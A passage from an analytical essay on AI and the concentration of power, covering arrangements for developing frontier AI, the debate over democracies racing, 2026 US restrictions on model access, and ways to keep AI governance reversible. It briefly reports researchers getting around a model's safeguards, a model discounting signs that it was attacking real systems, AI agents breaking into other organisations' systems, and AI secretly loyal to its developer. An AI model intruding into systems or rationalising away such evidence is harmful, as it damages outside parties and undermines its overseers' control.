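| One national project | Few systems to guard, but a tempting target | Less at home, perhaps more abroad | Greatest danger, since no domestic rival can resist | Quick, if its leaders admit the mistake |
| Several competing firms | More systems to guard | Strong, unless regulation restrains it | Rivals and the state can limit one firm | Firms can withdraw a model, and rivals can expose its faults |
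| International project | Few systems, but spies in any member state could reach them | Less among members, perhaps more with outsiders | Several governments would have to conspire | Slow, if members must agree |
| Open-weight release | Anyone can remove the safeguards | Followers catch up faster | Hardest to monopolise | Many people can find faults, but nobody can recall the model |

No arrangement does best on every test. Several regulated firms look like the best choice as long as no single copy of a model could cause a worldwide disaster and no firm is far ahead. If one copy could help someone kill billions, preventing misuse would matter most, and releasing that model openly would be indefensible. If one project were about to pull far ahead of everyone else, the case for sharing control among several governments would be much stronger.

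Konwinski's proposal also shows that there are options between few and many, since thousands of people can test a model without being able to copy it. This gives an open society much of the criticism it needs, although the owner can still end the testers' access.

### Must democracies get there first?

Many people who worry about concentrated power still want a democracy to build the most powerful AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should keep a clear lead by securing its supply chains and denying its adversaries advanced chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he warned that a dictator with superintelligence could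 use robot police and AI surveillance to rule permanently. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Very advanced AI may give its first owner overwhelming military power.
2. A closed regime with that power could lock in its rule.
3. A democracy would be less likely to do so, because its leaders face courts, elections and a free press.
4. Democracies should therefore make sure that they get there first.

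Aschenbrenner added that a comfortable lead would give a democracy time to make its AI safe. Finnveden and colleagues lend the second step some support, giving good reasons to think lock-in is feasible for a dominant institution with loyal AI. The third step is weaker than it looks, because a democracy's leaders could use the same AI to escape the courts and elections that restrain them. It also matters which democracy leads. The United States is the most likely to lead, and V-Dem's figures show its democracy declining sharply.

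Racing can also make the winner more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of permanent dictatorship is 20% if the democracy wins and 60% if the closed regime does. If the democracy has a 70% chance of winning, the overall risk is (0.7 × 20%) + (0.3 × 60%), or 32%. Racing harder might raise its chance of winning to 90% and cut the overall risk to 24%. But if the race also led the democracy to concentrate power, raising the risk if it wins from 20% to 30%, the overall risk would be 33%, slightly higher than the original 32%. A rushed system that nobody could control would be a further danger.

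The atomic bomb shows how a race can continue after the reason for it is gone. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, because they feared that Nazi Germany would get it first. As Bostrom recounts, they kept working after Germany's defeat. Most of them favoured international control of nuclear energy, but by then they had little say over it.

A democracy can also keep its lead by slowing its rivals instead of speeding up. This is the main argument for restricting chip exports. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Export controls reduce the pressure on American developers to rush, although China may see them as hostile and work harder to make its own chips.

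The case for democracies leading in AI is therefore stronger than the case for racing. It is reasonable to want freer countries to hold the strongest AI, provided that their leaders remain subject to law and use the lead to be careful. If a government suspends those legal limits to protect its lead, much of the reason for wanting it to lead is lost.

### Who controls access in late 2026?

The United States and its companies have far more computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the group's November estimate for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

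Chip production is even more lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need will be 73 times Huawei's usable supply in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

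The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the best closed American ones. Chinese companies can use imported chips and learn from published research and other companies' models. A large lead in hardware has therefore produced only a short lead in AI capabilities, which may be too short for the long safety pause Aschenbrenner hoped for.

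Within the United States, private companies build the most capable models, but the government increasingly decides who may use them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026), the White House refused, even though the European Union was pressing for its own firms to be included.

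On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security explains that the president couldn't lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress.

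Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which raised fears that people could use the model for cyberattacks. The department gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

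Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other companies still didn't know what the government would require of them.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about concentration. Outsiders found the flaw without having the model's weights, as Konwinski would hope. Anthropic could switch the model off within hours, which no developer could do with an open-weight model. But a few officials cut off users around the world without publishing their evidence or criteria. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law "a strained fit" for such an order.

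OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. If so, the government's attempt to control the most powerful AI could shorten the lead that supporters of a democratic advantage want to protect.

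According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still secret in October. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asked which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether companies could still share models with other governments. In another Lawfare article, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle argued that any system for licensing weights should include the legal protections Americans have against censorship, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

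Open-weight models are only months behind, so withholding an American model mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. The delay is still useful if defenders get the model early enough to fix the software that runs hospitals, banks and power grids before attackers have something similar. Keeping the model from European firms that want to fix their software wastes some of that time.

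## How can AI be governed so that mistakes stay reversible?

Whoever ends up holding the most capable AI will sometimes misuse it or trust it too much. Popper judged a government by whether people could dismiss it without bloodshed. If we apply his test to AI that does a government's work, it becomes four questions:

1. Who can stop the system, and how quickly?
2. Who can take it away from the people running it and give it to someone else?
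3. Who can read its instructions and check that it follows them?
4. If relying on it was a mistake, can people go back to doing the work themselves?

As Goldstein and Salib point out, voters can remove a bad government without knowing which policy would be best. But that achieves little if the new government can't change what the AI does.

The developer of an AI system often holds the power to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, describes how the company keeps research models in isolated test environments, monitors models' behaviour and blocks misuse. OpenAI runs these safeguards itself, so it also decides when to use them. Government agencies that buy AI seem less prepared to stop it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of US federal agencies plan to test AI agents, but fewer than a third have a documented procedure for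 shutting one down.

### A government that replaces its officials

The United Arab Emirates plans to move at least half of its federal services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. The Dutch government wants to cut 25,000 civil servants, about 15% of the total, partly by using AI. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) reports doubts that the government can do this, because many public tasks are still hard to automate and unions oppose the cuts.

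Neither plan hands over the whole state. An imaginary benefits agency shows how a government could get there through steps that each look reasonable.

| Step | What changes | What going back requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI drafts decisions and caseworkers sign them | Switching it off and accepting delays |
| 2 | AI decides routine claims, and the agency stops hiring | Moving staff back from other work |
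| 3 | The agency dismisses most caseworkers and scraps its old software | Years of hiring and training |
| 4 | Auditors and appeal bodies rely on the same AI | Finding out that something is wrong |
| 5 | AI replaces the police and army too, and obeys one leader | The leader's consent |

Going back gets much harder at step 3 because the staff who know how to do the work leave. Suppose the agency needs 1,000 caseworkers, and each experienced one can train two newcomers a year, who can then train others. If one government kept 50 caseworkers, its successor could have 1,350 after three years, within a four-year term. If it kept only five, its successor would need five years to pass 1,000. But the agency would have to pay those 50 people to practise a job that a machine does better, which would look wasteful until they were needed.

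Some American agencies are already short of people who could notice or repair a failure. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the Department of Agriculture on the difficulty of having staff check what AI does. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) cites a warning from Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, that job cuts had left the tax service with fewer employees able to develop and support AI tools, and that the service had no plan to fill the gap.

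At step 4 the government may not learn that anything is wrong, because an auditor's AI will tend to miss the same errors as the identical AI it checks. Reversal is still possible as long as people will carry out an order to switch the system off. At step 5 only a foreign invasion or a failure of the AI could make reversal possible, because every force that could remove the leader after a court ruling or an election obeys that leader. The Dutch plan exempts the police and the armed forces, which protects reversibility more than saving any number of desk jobs would.

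### Dividing control

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests ways to keep one person from controlling everything. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, multiple branches of government could oversee it, and security systems could limit even senior executives' access to their company's models.

A country could also have different institutions train and deploy a model. A company might train it and a ministry might run it, while a court or parliamentary committee would have to approve any change to its instructions. A secret change would then need accomplices in more than one institution.

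Using several AI suppliers protects a country against a company that has secretly built loyalty to itself into its model. It offers less protection against a president who can give the same order to every supplier's system. Nobody has tested these arrangements on AI that runs a state, and the evidence from ordinary constitutions is mixed. Dividing control works only if the people who hold each part are willing to use it, and according to V-Dem, the US Congress let the president take over many of its powers in 2025.

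### Audits and incident reports

Outside bodies can't correct a system if they don't know what it has done. Three American states have passed laws requiring large developers to disclose more about safety. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares these laws.

| State | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
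| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California's AI law covers few incidents because it sets a high bar for what developers must report. It defines catastrophic risk by events such as 50 or more deaths, or more than $1 billion of theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Reporting near misses would also be useful, because people can learn from them before anyone dies. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to such cases. He also asked for advice on requiring outside evaluators and a kill switch, which a bill he vetoed two years earlier would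 have required.

OpenAI now wants stricter rules as well. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company once opposed California's AI safety law but has asked the state to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It also supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors.

These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm. They have led to documents such as the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published partly to meet California's requirements. But readers can't tell from a company's framework whether its staff follow it.

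Evidence from pollution control suggests that the value of an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that checked their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and re-tested some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditing AI is harder than auditing pollution because no instrument measures a model's loyalty, but a developer that picks its own auditor has the same influence over it that the factories had over theirs.

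### AI that refuses

An AI official could also refuse to take part in an abuse of power, as human officials sometimes do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, so that nobody can use them as henchmen. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks.

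Obeying the law and refusing to help a tyrant can conflict. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The Nazis had arrested or driven out many deputies who would have voted against the act, but an AI that checked only the text of the law might have kept obeying. An AI that judged legitimacy for itself might have refused, but its developer would have had to decide in advance which governments deserve obedience.

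An AI usually does less lasting damage by wrongly refusing an order than by wrongly helping a coup. People can carry out the order themselves or ask a court to overrule the refusal, whereas after a coup there may be no independent court. This favours AI that declines to act and reports the order over AI that fights the government on its own judgement. It is another reason to keep some human caseworkers, since somebody has to do the work the AI refuses.

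There is little evidence that models would reliably refuse to help with a coup under pressure. Claude Mythos 5 discounted signs that it was attacking real systems, and people planning a coup could give a model more persuasive excuses for discounting such signs. A leader who controls training could also remove a model's rule against helping, so publishing the rule protects people only if outsiders can check that the model still follows it.

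### Powers that expire

Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years, because he thought the earth belonged to the living. If AI speeds up events, a law could expire after a certain amount of computation rather than a set number of years. Forethought thinks expiring laws are especially suitable for questions nobody can yet answer well, such as what rights AI systems should have.

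Expiry dates have a mixed record. The Enabling Act had a four-year limit, but a parliament with no opposition left renewed the law twice. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than four decades later. But several surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on renewing them.

An expiry date on a power works only if the people who decide whether to renew it are free to refuse and can manage without it. The benefits agency could not let its AI contract end if nobody knew how to pay the claims without the AI.

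### Preparing for what goes wrong

Some mistakes do their damage before anyone can reverse them. RAND (2026) wants the central goal of AI policy to be resilience, which it defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. This is broader than the recovery of a political order and includes, for example, keeping hospitals open when their software fails. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

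Part of the case for preparing defenses is that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only briefly. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that these capabilities spread within months whatever governments do, so defenders have to prepare anyway. Governments that kept trying to stop the spread would need more and more control over what people may build and publish. Emergency measures would bypass the usual democratic checks, and they could become permanent as each new technology raised the same fears.

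This is a good reason to start with resilience, but *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also admits that the federal government is bad at the ordinary policymaking resilience requires. The goal is also vague, and the more than 50 experts that ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* drew on could not entirely agree on a definition. Resilience also helps whoever is in charge, since backup power and secure networks would help a dictatorship recover from a crisis just as they would help a democracy.

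### Whose values should an AI official apply?

Even a lawful AI official would have discretion in many cases, so its values would matter. Pluralistic alignment means training AI to reflect the values of many groups instead of one. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, adds that it should keep up as values change. If the researchers who gathered at Dartmouth College in 1956 to study AI had succeeded in building it and given it their values, Freedman argues, it would seem repressive today and would hold back moral change. The proposed remedy has three stages:

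1. Learn a few basic preferences from many people's choices, and model each person as a mixture of them.
2. When the AI has several possible answers, let a jury of these models rank them and vote.
3. As values change, ask new people some of the old questions and add models of them to the jury.

Anyone can inspect how the jury voted, but the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose nine jurors rank three answers as follows:

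| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Whoever picks the voting rule can pick the AI's answer. If the answer with the most first choices wins, the AI gives answer A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates B, which has the fewest first choices, and passes its two votes to C, which then beats A by five to four. A rule based on head-to-head contests chooses B, which would beat A by five to four and C by six to three.

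Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, but this test doesn't show that the method would follow real moral change. New jurors also have to be mixtures of the original basic preferences, so the system might not be able to represent a truly new value.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave 746 people AI representatives that negotiated a budget for AI safety on their behalf. Participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI, but most would rather have taken part themselves. In experiments with simulated people, representatives had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Their influence also depended on which company's model they ran on. Citizens with better agents or instructions could therefore gain an advantage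 that they wouldn't have when voting.

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) objects that a system can give varied answers while its categories stay fixed. In one project, participants proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced them to six, including safety and comfort. The developers then used majority votes to turn people's comparisons of images into training data. People preferred the resulting model's images more often than the original's, but neutral judgements remained common, and some may have reflected disagreement that a majority vote hides.

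Mushkani argues that people affected by a system need a right to contest and revise its categories, as well as a chance to give their opinions. For example, a benefits agency might know what every group thinks about disability, but claimants couldn't correct its mistakes without a way to change its definition of "disabled". Pluralistic alignment may make an AI official fairer, but people would still need the power to overrule it.

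### Can a society protect openness without locking it in?

A majority, or anyone with enough force, could abolish all these safeguards, but making them permanent would itself be lock-in. Popper's paradox of tolerance raised a similar problem, though no machine existed then that could enforce his answer forever. People could not correct an AI that defended democracy against every order, but an AI that accepted corrections might also accept them from a dictator. A reader of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* suggested letting an obedient AI researcher design an unchangeable AI to guard democracy. The reply was that this would not remove the problem, because people would then have to trust the researcher.

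Germany's constitution offers a partial solution. It forbids amendments that would abolish its basic democratic principles, but its last article lets the German people freely adopt a new constitution. However, an AI guardian could keep enforcing such a ban even if nearly everyone wanted something else, which Germany's human judges and officials could hardly do for long.

A constitution for the age of AI could give special protection only to the means of correcting mistakes, such as elections, free speech and the power to switch AI systems off. People could change even these, but only slowly, perhaps by votes in three successive parliaments. The delay would prevent a frightened majority from abolishing them in a week, but not a majority that lasted. This arrangement lets people repair a badly designed safeguard, but it accepts some risk that a society will choose to stop being open. It also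 assumes that no ruler controls the forces that would have to respect the vote.

MacAskill suggests aiming for a state he calls viatopia, in which society hasn't decided on its ideal future but is well placed to reach a very good one. Such a society would be rich, safe from catastrophe and good at making collective decisions, and it would keep its options open. Formally, the expected value of viatopia is at least half that of being guaranteed the best feasible outcome.

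Goldstein and Salib think this sounds liberal but could justify illiberal means. Suppose a small, well-meaning group has a 20% chance of seizing power and creating a society worth 50% of the maximum, while keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce one worth 45%. If failure is worth nothing, the coup is worth only 10% on average, so anyone comparing averages would choose democracy. But only the coup could reach the 50% threshold, so anyone whose goal was to reach it would choose the coup. This is a fair objection to making a threshold the goal, but it applies less to MacAskill's practical proposals, which include guarding against coups.

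MacAskill and Toby Ord have also proposed a "long reflection", a period of safety, perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity would work out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a liberal society could avoid major change for so long. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years, and they think preventing change on that scale might require banning AI development or space settlement. If the long reflection only means continuing to debate values, free societies already do that. If a superintelligence does the reflecting for us, people must either obey its conclusions, which would be illiberal, or remain free to ignore them.

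A supporter could reply that only irreversible steps have to wait and that growth can continue meanwhile. Forethought, for example, suggests allowing travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement. But enforcing such a rule on every country and company for centuries might require something close to a dominant institution. A ban that lapses after 20 years unless countries renew it would be less dangerous to openness but would also give less protection.

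### Is there time for trial and error?

Popper's piecemeal reforms work only if people have time to notice a failure and respond. Suppose a government takes six months to see that an AI system is failing, six more to find out why, a year to pass a law and a year to carry it out. If developers release a new model every six months, they will have released six more by the time the remedy is in place.

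Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI spreads slowly where safety matters. That may no longer be safe to assume. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn that US operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Slow adoption would also give little protection against a coup, since a small group could use AI long before most offices did.

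Forethought therefore looks for ways to slow the fastest stage of AI progress. Each country has a reason to race if its rivals do. But political leaders have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months and might remove them from power. They would also probably find out if a rival cheated. The United States could start by limiting how much new power generation it builds each year, and continue if China did the same.

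OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor the model. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. This would build trial and error into development, because a company would have to test its safeguards at one level before moving to the next.

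The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would measure progress mainly by how well a model predicts text, a score that OpenAI's chief scientist admits is hard to compare between companies. Developers can also slow down on their own. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks, which may be long enough for engineers to fix a fault, but few legislatures could pass a law that quickly.
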